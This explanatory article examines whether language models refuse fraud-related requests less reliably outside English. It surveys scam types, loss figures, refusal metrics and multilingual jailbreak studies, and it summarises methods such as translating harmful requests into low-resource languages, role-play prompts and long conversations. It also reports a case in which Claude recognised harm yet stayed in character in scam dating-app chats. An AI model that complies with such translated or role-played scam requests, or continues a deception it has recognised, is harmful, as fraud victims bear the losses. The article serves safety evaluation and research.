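# Fraudulent messages from language models in languages other than English, and how refusals vary by language

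## Scam messages, refusals and the languages models know well

Online fraud depends heavily on text in a language the target reads, such as an email that seems to come from a bank, chat messages from a supposed investment adviser or a job offer on WhatsApp. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write and translate such text in dozens of languages. Developers train their models to refuse requests plainly meant to cheat someone, but models refuse more reliably in some languages than in others, and English is usually among the better protected. How much this unevenness matters for fraud is in dispute, and judging it requires some knowledge of how scams work, how models come to refuse and how researchers count refusals.

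### Five kinds of fraud

Phishing is the use of messages that appear to come from a trusted sender to obtain passwords, payment details or money. *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros*, a 2026 article from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), describes a typical case in which scammers send a text in the postal service's name about a waiting parcel and request a few euros in charges. The payment page collects the card details.

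In fake customer-support fraud, the sender poses as service staff of a bank, shop or delivery firm. This overlaps with phishing, but the fraudster usually stays in the conversation and steers the victim through each step. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), a simulation of 18,648 fraud dialogues, treats the fake shop assistant and the fake logistics agent as separate roles, each with its own dialogues.

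In investment fraud, victims pay into a fictitious or worthless investment. They typically see invented profits on a fake trading platform and are asked to pay taxes and fees when they try to withdraw the money. In romance baiting, the fraudster first builds a false romantic or friendly relationship with the victim, then leads them to the same kind of platform. Many people call this "pig butchering", a term that INTERPOL (2024) wants to retire because it stigmatises victims.

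Task scams offer high pay for trivial online work, such as liking videos or rating product images. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2024), the "job" comes in sets of about forty tasks and often pays small sums at first. Then the worker has to pay a deposit to finish the next set and collect the earnings shown in the app. Those earnings are fake, and workers who pay the deposit lose it.

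The sums differ enormously. The table uses complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, as reported in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and gives the closest official category for each kind of fraud.

| Kind of fraud | Closest FBI category | Complaints, 2025 | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | about $1,100 |
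| Fake customer support | Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | about $44,700 |
| Investment fraud | Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | about $118,500 |
| Romance baiting | Confidence/romance | 23,159 | $929 million | about $40,100 |
| Task scams | Employment | 24,688 | $363 million | about $14,700 |

The categories overlap, but the FBI gives every complaint a single crime type. A romance scam that ended on a fake trading platform may therefore be counted as investment fraud, and a phishing message that led to a larger theft may not be counted as phishing. Even so, most of the expensive frauds involve a long conversation.

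### Where the text comes in

Most of these scams have three stages: making first contact, building trust or alarm, and extracting money. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), the company's account of fraud networks it had banned, calls them the ping, the zing and the sting. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) calls the stages of romance baiting hook, line and sinker.

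To make first contact, the fraudster sends many short messages, such as texts that appear to have reached a wrong number, and expects most people to ignore them. The second stage needs far more writing. In romance baiting, the fraudster chats daily for weeks or months, keeping up a consistent persona with someone who may ask awkward questions. In a fake-support scam, this stage may last ten minutes, and the fraudster relies on fear, telling the customer that an account is under attack and they must act now. To extract the money, the fraudster sends transfer instructions, invented fee notices and, later, excuses for why the money cannot be returned. Phishing combines all three stages in one message and a web page.

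Much of the labour in online scams goes into writing messages. Scam compounds are sites, often in Southeast Asia, where many workers, some of them trafficked, run online fraud. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 compound insiders. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building, and senior staff took over once the victim was ready to pay.

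### When bad grammar gave scams away

Fraudsters have long had to hire capable writers or accept text that might expose them, even in English. *Outsourcing manipulation*, a 2021 report by the security firm Intel 471, describes criminals advertising on underground forums for native English speakers to help with business email compromise. In this type of fraud, the criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get money transferred, and a clumsy sentence can make a senior employee suspicious.

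In other languages, grammar was only part of the difficulty. Japanese verb forms reflect the relation between writer and reader, so a supplier writing to a stranger about an invoice must choose a suitable level of politeness as well as the correct words. Ryan Kalember of the security firm Proofpoint told the news site The Record that phishing in Japanese was rare for years because attackers could manage neither the language nor the cultural fit (*Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*). He thinks language models have removed that protection.

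Iceland lost much of the protection its language gave against foreign scammers before chatbots existed. Translation software once turned the Icelandic word for "youth" into "Youtube", but around 2018 it became good enough to use. In 2019, the Press Herald reported that police put the past year's losses to foreign scammers at $13 million. The messages fooled people even though they still had the odd capital letters and syntax of machine translation. Iceland had also just lifted its limits on sending money abroad, so the losses cannot all be blamed on better translation.

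In Estonia, fraudsters got past the language barrier by hiring speakers as well as by using AI. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025* states that the barrier collapsed that year, and reports that criminals were already using AI for phishing emails and websites. For phone scams, however, foreign call centres recruited Estonian speakers. A single scam often involved two or three of them, playing a health-insurance clerk, a bank official and a police officer.

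### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, does not specifically teach the model to refuse requests, so it can continue a phishing email as well as it can a recipe.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests during safety training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, summarise the common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a model's answers to harmful and harmless requests. A separate reward model learns to predict those judgements, and developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Staff or contractors also attack the model before release, which is called red teaming, and developers fix the weaknesses they find.

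A company that runs a model can add two further safeguards. The first is a guard model, a separate model that screens requests or answers for harm and can block them. The second is account monitoring, which tracks a customer's behaviour over time. OpenAI has used it to ban scam networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Both safeguards depend on someone other than the fraudster running the system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, can run it without either.

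Fraudulent messages are hard for models to refuse reliably because so much of the text looks innocent. A real delivery notice and a fake one may be identical apart from the link. Gressel and colleagues make the same point about romance baiting, where the requests amount to friendly conversation and the harmful purpose emerges only over a long exchange. A model that can identify phishing may also still write it. In *GuardPhish* (2026), a study of open models, Gemma 2 (27B), Qwen 2.5 (7B) and Phi-3 (14B) were good at detecting phishing intent but still generated malicious content at high rates.

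English is the most common language of the web, where developers get much of their pre-training text. Safety training also needs large sets of labelled examples and people to judge answers, and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that these are scarce or missing for many languages. Developers have mostly built their methods and tests for English and a few other well-documented languages. Refusals are therefore less reliable in languages with little training text. In 2023, Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests machine-translated into such languages, and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) still finds a gap in newer open models.

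### High-resource and low-resource languages

Researchers sort languages by how much digital text exists for training models. A low-resource language has little such text, however many people speak it. Yong and colleagues put English, Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi in the high-resource group, Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai and Hebrew in the middle group, and Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in the low-resource group. Bengali ranks below Italian even though it has several times as many speakers. By their figures, about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages.

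People's efforts can improve the support a language gets. Google Translate added Icelandic, which has about 400,000 speakers, in 2009, ahead of many larger languages, because an employee from Reykjavík wanted it there, and students and staff at the city's university volunteered to help collect voice samples. Languages in the bottom group also differ widely. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for four West African languages, notes that Yoruba has the largest online presence of the four, while Igala, with around 2 million speakers, has no established place in multilingual benchmarks.

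"High-resource" and "low-resource" are relative labels, and studies apply them differently. Yong and colleagues classify Hindi as high-resource, but Lemofouet and colleagues include work on Hindi among methods for low-resource languages. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two studies may therefore cover quite different languages.

### What the measures count

Suppose a tester sends a model a set of harmful requests. Each answer falls into one of three groups. The model may refuse. It may give a usable harmful answer. Or it may produce something unusable: gibberish, an answer to a different question, or a bare translation of the request. The two main measures are

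$$\text{Refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests refused}}{\text{all harmful requests}} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{\text{harmful requests with a usable harmful answer}}{\text{all harmful requests}} \times 100\%$$

They add up to 100% only if no answer is unusable. Here is an invented set of 100 requests, put to one model in three languages:

| | Refused | Usable | Unusable | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
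|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 8% |
| Language B | 55 | 35 | 10 | 55% | 35% |
| Language C | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30% | 35% |

The model refuses much less often in C than in B, but a fraudster gets the same number of working messages from either. Subtracting C's refusal rate from 100% gives 70%, twice the true attack success rate.

Real results can be more lopsided than this. When Yong and colleagues gave GPT-4 requests in Hmong, the model refused 4.62%, engaged with 28.85% and gave unclear answers to the other 66.53%. They counted any on-topic engagement as a success, even if it didn't produce a message someone could send. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in African languages, similarly sorts answers into compliance, refusal and "deflection", meaning off-target or incoherent output.

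Success rates also depend on whether refusals are included in the denominator. *GuardPhish* describes its attack success rate as the share of a model's substantive outputs that are ready to use as phishing material. By that measure, which leaves out refusals, the invented model would score 80% in language A, 78% in B and 50% in C, so A would look the worst even though it is the best protected.

The answers a model does give also vary in quality by language. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a language model to score the harmfulness of other models' answers out of 100. On a set of adversarially worded requests, answers from Llama-3.1-8B that were not refusals averaged 73 in English and 51 in other languages. Part of the gap arose because a fixed length limit cut off more of the non-English answers. The paper's main explanation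 is that the models handle long role-play requests less competently outside English, which does not reflect better safety.

Over-refusal is the opposite error, declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one:

$$\text{Over-refusal rate} = \frac{\text{harmless requests refused}}{\text{all harmless requests}} \times 100\%$$

Models may also refuse harmless requests, such as one from a bank employee who wants a sample phishing email for staff training. How often they do so depends greatly on which harmless requests the tester picks. *TukaBench* used harmless counterparts of harmful requests, and models often refused close to half of them. *HealMed* (2026) asked ordinary medical questions in nine languages, and GPT-4o, the most reluctant of four models, refused 0.44% overall and 2% in Zulu. Over-refusal does not always rise as training text gets scarcer. In *How I Aligned Your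 Model* (2026), which paired harmless requests with near-identical harmful ones, the open model Olmo refused 47.9% of the harmless ones in Czech and only 6.5% in Amharic. A refusal rate for harmful requests, whether low or high, means little without the rate for harmless ones; a model that refused everything, for example, would score 100%.

### Translated tests and native tests

Most researchers compare languages by translating English requests. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), for example, pairs 100 English requests with Somali counterparts, and 20 of the pairs belong to a category that includes fraud. Because both requests in a pair are for the same thing, a difference in refusals should come from the language.

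That holds only if the translation is good. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate and could not tell how many of GPT-4's unclear answers were caused by a garbled request. Checking the translations helps. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, a judge model rated 99.7% of one translated set as keeping the original intent. But a sentence can keep its intent and still not sound like something a native speaker would write. Translation easily loses register, the level or variety of a language, and the mixing of languages that Lemofouet and colleagues describe as a normal way of communicating in much of Africa.

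A translated test also carries over the scams of the country it came from. An Estonian fraudster's script relies on the PIN codes of Smart-ID, the app Estonians use to log in to their banks, and on the Health Insurance Fund, neither of which would appear in a translated American request. Native tests, which speakers write from scratch, can include such details, but their requests have no English equivalents for comparison. If a model refuses fewer of them, the cause may be the language or the requests themselves.

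## Three views of what uneven refusal means for fraud

Suppose a model refuses to write a fake bank message in English but writes one in Tamil. Some researchers would call that a safety failure that leaves Tamil speakers more exposed to fraud. Others would first check the translation, and would expect a different result from another model or in another language. Investigators of real scam operations might doubt that the test matters much, since a scammer who asks for an innocent-looking translation can get it in either language.

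Few of these people argue with one another directly. Most write about harmful requests in general, about weapons, or about accounts a company has banned, so applying their work to fraud often requires an inference they did not make.

### The safety-gap view

Much of the research on multilingual safety treats weaker refusal outside English as a failure to protect people. For fraud, the argument has four premises:

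1. Models refuse harmful requests, including requests for scam text, less reliably in many languages than in English.
2. The cause lies in how developers train models. Most safety training is in English and only partly carries over.
3. A scammer who wants to cheat Tamil speakers needs text in Tamil, and so benefits from the weaker refusals without looking for them.
4. Easier access to such text means more victims, or larger losses, among Tamil speakers.

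If all four hold, Tamil speakers bear a risk that English speakers do not, and developers could reduce it.

Lemofouet and colleagues support the first two premises. They blame the shortage of training text and human judgements, safety behaviour that transfers poorly from English, and tests that overlook local culture. They warn that speakers of these languages can be less protected as a result. Their example is a model that, in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe, which is a very different harm from phishing.

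*Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of tests for models used in India, deals more directly with fraud. One part consists of fifty harmful requests, some of them about fraud, in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, all of which a model should refuse. *Inspect India Evals* treats refusal in English followed by compliance in Tamil as a safety failure, and as the reason the model is dangerous to offer in Tamil. Another part covers UPI, India's instant payment system, with requests ranging from help with a legitimate payment to writing phishing messages.

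The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar case about weapons and advanced cyberattacks in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief states that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and that most tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Not all attackers work in English, and they can switch language, script or dialect for the part of a task where a model's safeguards are weakest. The brief also describes joint tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which safeguards against requests worded to get around refusals were consistently the weakest, especially outside English.

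The brief does not discuss fraud, so it supports the safety-gap view only by inference, and the analogy is imperfect. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask in the least protected language and translate the answer, which puts speakers of that language in no more danger than anyone else. A scammer could do the same to cheat English speakers. Tamil speakers face a special risk only if scammers mostly make their requests in their victims' language, which is not always the case. OpenAI describes a fake investment chat aimed at people in the United States that the scammers had translated from Chinese.

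The Frontier Model Forum also asks testers to measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, as well as whether the model refuses. The fourth premise would find this standard hard to meet, because a scammer who gets a Tamil message from a model may be no better off if a hired writer or another model would have supplied one just as good.

### The language-ability view

Yong and colleagues found a large gap in GPT-4 in 2023, and the dispute is over how far that result extends to other models and languages. The doubters reason as follows:

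1. A test in another language measures several things at once: whether the translation kept the meaning, whether the model understood it, whether the model can write a useful answer, and whether it declines.
2. Translation quality and language ability vary widely between languages, and both change as systems improve.
3. When researchers separate these effects, the difference in refusals depends on the model and the kind of request, and it sometimes favours the language other than English.

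Knowing only that a request is not in English therefore does not reliably show how easily scammers will get help. Finding out would require testing the particular language, model and type of request.

Much of the support for this view comes from two studies. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that just translating a harmful request into one of four African languages now mostly fails, but that longer conversations often succeed, including in English. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, found that most models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, including on crime and fraud, although open models complied more in Korean when the requests were short and direct.

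Whether refusals are more or less frequent than in English can also depend on the model, even for the same task. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a test in five Indian languages, when the prompt suggested ordinary use, Gemma 3 (27B) refused harmful requests more often in all five than in English, while Qwen3 (32B) refused them less often in all five. The kind of request also matters. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* recommends reporting results for direct and adversarially worded requests separately because they measure different things.

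Weak language ability can look like caution. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise by national AI safety institutes, one agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) failed a Hindi task because it had translated the Hindi names into English. A tester who recorded only whether the task succeeded could mistake this failure for safe behaviour. Weak ability does offer some protection against fraud until the model improves, since a model that writes poor Zulu also writes poor scam messages in Zulu.

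Poor translation can hide a model's weaknesses as well as create false ones. In Marx and Dunaiski's study, native speakers obtained more harmful answers than machine translation did, though the difference was negligible in Kiswahili. They conclude that weaknesses persist across languages, so their study could also be placed under the safety-gap view. Lee and colleagues suggest that some models treat Korean as a sign of risk, and note that refusals of harmless requests also rose in Korean. Neither study was designed to explain who becomes a victim of fraud, so using them to play down that risk is an inference.

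Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the possible causes statistically. They borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners need to tell a weak pupil from a hard question. Their formula for the chance that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(A - D)\big), \qquad A = \theta_j + \delta_{jL}, \qquad D = \beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL}$$

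The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The term $A$ describes the model, where $\theta_j$ is its general tendency to respond safely and $\delta_{jL}$ is how far that tendency shifts in language $L$. The term $D$ describes the difficulty, where $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the extra difficulty shared by all requests in language $L$, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty specific to this request in that language. The factor $\alpha_i$ reflects how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. For English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are set to zero.

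If safety training simply failed to carry over from English, $\delta$ should be negative for most models in most other languages. Zhang and colleagues found that pattern in the GPT and Claude families and the reverse in Grok and DeepSeek. More than a third of the configurations they tested (each a model with particular sampling settings) did worst in English, which counts against the safety-gap view.

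Their results also fit poorly with the language-ability view. A mistranslated request should produce a large $\tau$, and a few did, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Overall, though, translation quality explained almost none of the variation in $\tau$. The researchers also checked whether models in the Grok family gave safer answers outside English because they misunderstood the requests, and found that this was not the reason. Based on a small sample, they suggest that cultural mismatch may play a part, but they do not know why some models do worse in English.

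### The ordinary-request view

OpenAI and Anthropic investigate the misuse of their own models, and much of the fraud they describe would be hard for any model to refuse. Their reports suggest this argument:

1. Scammers mostly ask for things that honest people also want, such as a translation, better grammar or a conversation in character.
2. The model sees the request but usually not the false identity, the payment page or the victim.
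3. A model that refused all such requests would turn away a great many honest users.
4. A scam operation leaves traces that no single request contains, such as linked accounts, shared internet infrastructure and thousands of parallel conversations.

On this reasoning, catching fraud depends mainly on watching accounts and networks. A difference in refusals between Tamil and English matters little, because the model would answer most of the requests in both languages.

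OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places translation in a "gray zone" of requests that may be innocent or abusive depending on context. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour rather than relying on isolated exchanges. Most requests it saw from scammers were simple tasks like translation. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the instructions behind a network of deceptive dating apps read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

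Requests to polish text are just as hard to refuse. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes recruitment scammers, active mainly in Eastern Europe, who gave Claude clumsy English and asked it to make the text sound like a native speaker's. Many honest job applicants ask for the same help. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), its investigators find such cases using guard models and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations to reveal patterns.

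The claim that uneven refusal between languages is unimportant is an inference from what the two companies' investigators emphasise, and neither company states it. The companies' evidence is also selective, because it covers only the operations they detected. OpenAI writes that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, but that statement is about hacking operations, not scams.

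Account monitoring cannot reach someone running an open-weight model at home, and OpenAI acknowledges that scam centres often try to start again after a ban. Monitoring may also work less well in some languages. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 wrongly flagged legitimate emails more often in Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, on average, than in English, although sorting emails is a different job from tracking accounts.

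The dating-app case also offers some evidence that refusals could help. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. In some of these, the user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A model trained to act on such signs might have stopped some of those conversations, though most conversations in the case contained none.

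### Where the views part

The disagreement is easier to locate if the harm from uneven refusal is written as a rough product:

$$\text{added losses} \approx R \times g \times s \times v$$

Here $R$ is the number of texts that scammers ask models for in a given language. The gap $g$ is the share of those texts that models supply but would have refused in English, minus the share that they refuse but would have supplied in English. $s$ is the share of the extra texts that scammers could not have got elsewhere, and $v$ is the average loss that each such text adds. If any factor is near zero, uneven refusal adds little fraud, even if laboratory tests show a wide gap.

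The safety-gap view holds only if all four factors are substantial. Holders of the language-ability view dispute the size of $g$ and even its sign. On the ordinary-request view, $g$ may be large for openly criminal requests but close to zero for the requests scammers make.

| Question | Safety-gap view | Language-ability view | Ordinary-request view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models refuse fraud requests less in some languages? | Yes, especially where training text is scarce | With some models; others refuse more | Perhaps, if the request is openly criminal |
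| Is the cause lasting? | Yes, until developers extend safety training | Partly; it changes as models improve | It makes little difference |
| Would a model refuse a real scammer's request? | More often in English | It depends on the wording and the model | Seldom, in any language |
| Does fluent local-language text add victims? | Yes | Only if the model writes the language well | Less than reach and targeting do |

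If refusals are uneven because models are weak in some languages, the gap should close as models come to understand the requests they now misread. If the cause is missing safety training, better language ability could make the problem worse for a time, because models would write more convincing fraudulent messages while still failing to refuse. Testing successive models should therefore help to tell the two explanations apart.

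Ordinary refusal tests cannot establish how models respond to real scammers' requests. Testers usually write plainly harmful requests so that they know refusal is the correct answer, but scammers have good reason to avoid such wording. The test setting may also raise the refusal rate. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* reports that models refused more when explicitly told they were being evaluated, in all 24 combinations of model and language. Scammers who are refused can often go elsewhere, which makes $s$ smaller. OpenAI increasingly finds that the people it bans were using several companies' models.

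OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) casts doubt on the value of fluent text. AI-written content did not seem to be decisive in the operations it covers, and in a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, targeted advertising appeared to be a key driver of engagement. Scripps News reported that Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that abusers had made "incremental efficiency gains". Such gains can still add victims. If a model lets one worker hold twice as many conversations in Indonesian, losses may rise even if no message is more persuasive than before, because the number of texts, $R$, would grow while $v$ stayed the same.

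Fraud requests written by native speakers could provide evidence against the safety-gap view. The first premise would fail for fraud if current models refused these requests about as often in low-resource languages as in English, without also refusing harmless requests more often. It would count against the fourth premise if refusal rates differed clearly between the languages of otherwise similar countries, but scam messages and losses did not differ to match.

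The language-ability view would be hard to defend if a gap persisted after careful human translation in models that write the language well, and kept the same direction over several generations of models. Zhang and colleagues' finding on translation quality already weakens part of the case, but it does not affect the claim that the gap can reverse, which their results support.

The best test of the ordinary-request view would be to take scammers' actual requests from banned accounts and give them to one model in several languages. If the model refused many of them in English but few in Tamil, language would matter after all. Proof that scammers deliberately switch languages to get past refusals would also count against the view. And if account monitoring missed far more scams in some languages than in others, the proposed alternative to refusals would also work unevenly across languages.

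## How refusal of harmful requests varies by language

Researchers usually measure refusals with sets of harmful requests that cover fraud along with weapons, drugs, hate speech and many other subjects. These tests give evidence about the size and direction of the gap $g$ and which models have it, but they cannot show whether anyone loses money.

### The 79% figure

The best-known result, now dated, comes from a 2023 study by Yong and colleagues. They took 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of blunt one-line instructions, machine-translated them into twelve languages and gave them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. People labelled the answers. The study reported that GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% in each high- or mid-resource language and under 1% in English.

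The 79% and the 15% are not on the same footing. For the 79%, Yong and colleagues imagined an attacker who tries each request in all four low-resource languages, and they counted a success if GPT-4 complied in any of them. The 15% ceiling refers to one language at a time. Someone with four attempts will usually do better than someone with one, even if the model guards every language equally well. The study's own numbers allow a fairer comparison (the averages here are simple means of the four languages in each group):

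| Language group | Average of single languages | Highest single language | Success in any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani) | 35.2% | 53.1% (Zulu) | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource (Ukrainian, Bengali, Thai, Hebrew) | 8.3% | 13.3% (Bengali) | 21.9% |
| High-resource (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian, Hindi) | 3.4% | 6.5% (Hindi) | 11.0% |

Simple probability accounts for most of the jump in the last column. If $p_k$ is the success rate in language $k$, and successes in the four low-resource languages were independent of one another, the combined rate would be

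$$1-\prod_{k=1}^{4}(1-p_k) = 1-(0.469\times 0.569\times 0.712\times 0.840)\approx 84\%$$

The measured 79% is a little lower, which suggests that the same requests tended to work in several languages.

When languages are compared on the same basis, requests in low-resource languages look less successful than the headline figure suggests, working about a third of the time on average in any one language. But the relative gap is wider. In the headline figures, the success rate for low-resource languages is about five times that for the others. Compared with high-resource languages alone, their combined rate is seven times as high and their average rate ten times as high.

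The combined success rate is relevant to an attacker who can try several languages and translate the answer back into English. A fraudster who wants GPT-4 to write directly in Zulu can try only that language, so the relevant rate is 53%. For Guarani, the rate is 16%, mostly because GPT-4 often gave unclear answers.

Yong and colleagues also tried a well-known role-play prompt in English, and GPT-4 complied 56% of the time, slightly more often than it did with plain requests in Zulu. The large gap they found between languages was therefore in how GPT-4 handled plain requests.

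### Tests of later models

Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, looked for the same pattern in the 24 official languages of the European Union. They gave five models of that year 100 harmful requests in each language, along with 100 harmless ones that merely looked harmful. Google Translate did the translating, and GPT-4o mini sorted the answers. For each model they then fitted the curve

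$$P(\text{model complies}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

where $x$ is the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. A negative $\beta_1$ means that the model complies more often as text in the language gets scarcer.

$\beta_1$ was −0.15 for GPT-4o and −0.19 for Mistral Large 2, both highly significant. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, then when one language has a hundredth as much text as another, the odds of a harmful answer in it are about twice as high for GPT-4o and 2.4 times as high for Mistral Large 2. Kanepajs and colleagues found no significant relation between the amount of text and harmful answers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B. None of the five models refused harmless requests significantly more often in languages with less text.

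These slopes are gentle compared with the 2023 results, but the languages also differ, and few EU languages are as poorly documented as Zulu or Hmong. By the paper's count, only 2.2 million people in the EU have a low-resource official language as their mother tongue. Of 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian, two had become harmless in translation, and Kanepajs and colleagues warn that translation errors of this size could overturn a borderline result.

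*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) covered a wider range of languages. It tested six models in ten languages on 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied set than AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to plainly worded requests in eight of those languages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Arabic | Korean | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
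|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 19.0 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 33.0 | 49.5 |

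The rate of unsafe answers varies much more between models than it does, in general, between English and other languages. GPT-4o's rate hardly changed across languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers most often in English and Swahili. The four open-weight models mostly gave more unsafe answers in languages with less available text, and Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali.

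Larger models did not reliably close the safety gap between languages. Llama 3.1 70B was almost as unsafe in Telugu as the 8B version, and Qwen2.5 14B gave more than twice as many unsafe answers in Swahili as the smaller Qwen2.5 model. Perhaps the smaller model wrote Swahili too badly to be harmful. Atil and colleagues reported only the rate of unsafe answers, not the rate of invalid ones, which would help test this explanation.

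Results on the 520 AdvBench requests allow a rough comparison with 2023, when GPT-4 complied with 13% of them in Bengali. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% in Bengali and to no more than that in any of the other nine languages. The drop is steep, although the two studies define success differently, GPT-4o was also the judge, and AdvBench had been public for two years, so developers may have trained against it. The drop was also not universal. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 52% of the same requests in Bengali and under 2% in English.

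Scarce text need not mean very few speakers or a distant continent. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found wide gaps inside the EU. Their test set, RefusEU, has 1,400 harmful requests in each of twelve languages, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Instead of translating an English list, they had two open models write requests in each language from the same instructions, then used guard models to discard any that were not harmful. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, for five of the seven open-weight models they tested:

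| Model | English | German | Italian | Polish | Slovenian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 35.6 | 42.5 | 31.7 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 14.8 | 14.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to under 1% of requests in English and German, 15% in Lithuanian and 35% in Latvian, while the 70B version stayed below 10% in all twelve languages. Mistral Nemo complied so often in English that a fraudster would have had little reason to try another language. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b shows that an open-weight model can have nearly the same rate of harmful answers across languages, at least on this test.

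gpt-oss-20b almost always replied with the same one-line refusal in English, whatever the language of the request, and only 13% of its answers to Latvian requests were in Latvian. RefusEU contains no harmless requests, so its results cannot show whether the model would refuse those in Latvian just as often.

The Latvian requests might still have been easier to answer than the English ones, but a manual check makes this somewhat less likely. A reviewer judged 98 to 100 of the 100 requests sampled in each language to be dangerous, though the reviewer worked from machine translations into English.

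### Differences by type of harm

An average over all harmful requests can hide large differences between subjects. The clearest evidence comes from *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026), which reports a joint test by government AI institutes, led by Singapore's. The institutes tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, or had native speakers check machine translations, but used only part of the set for some languages.

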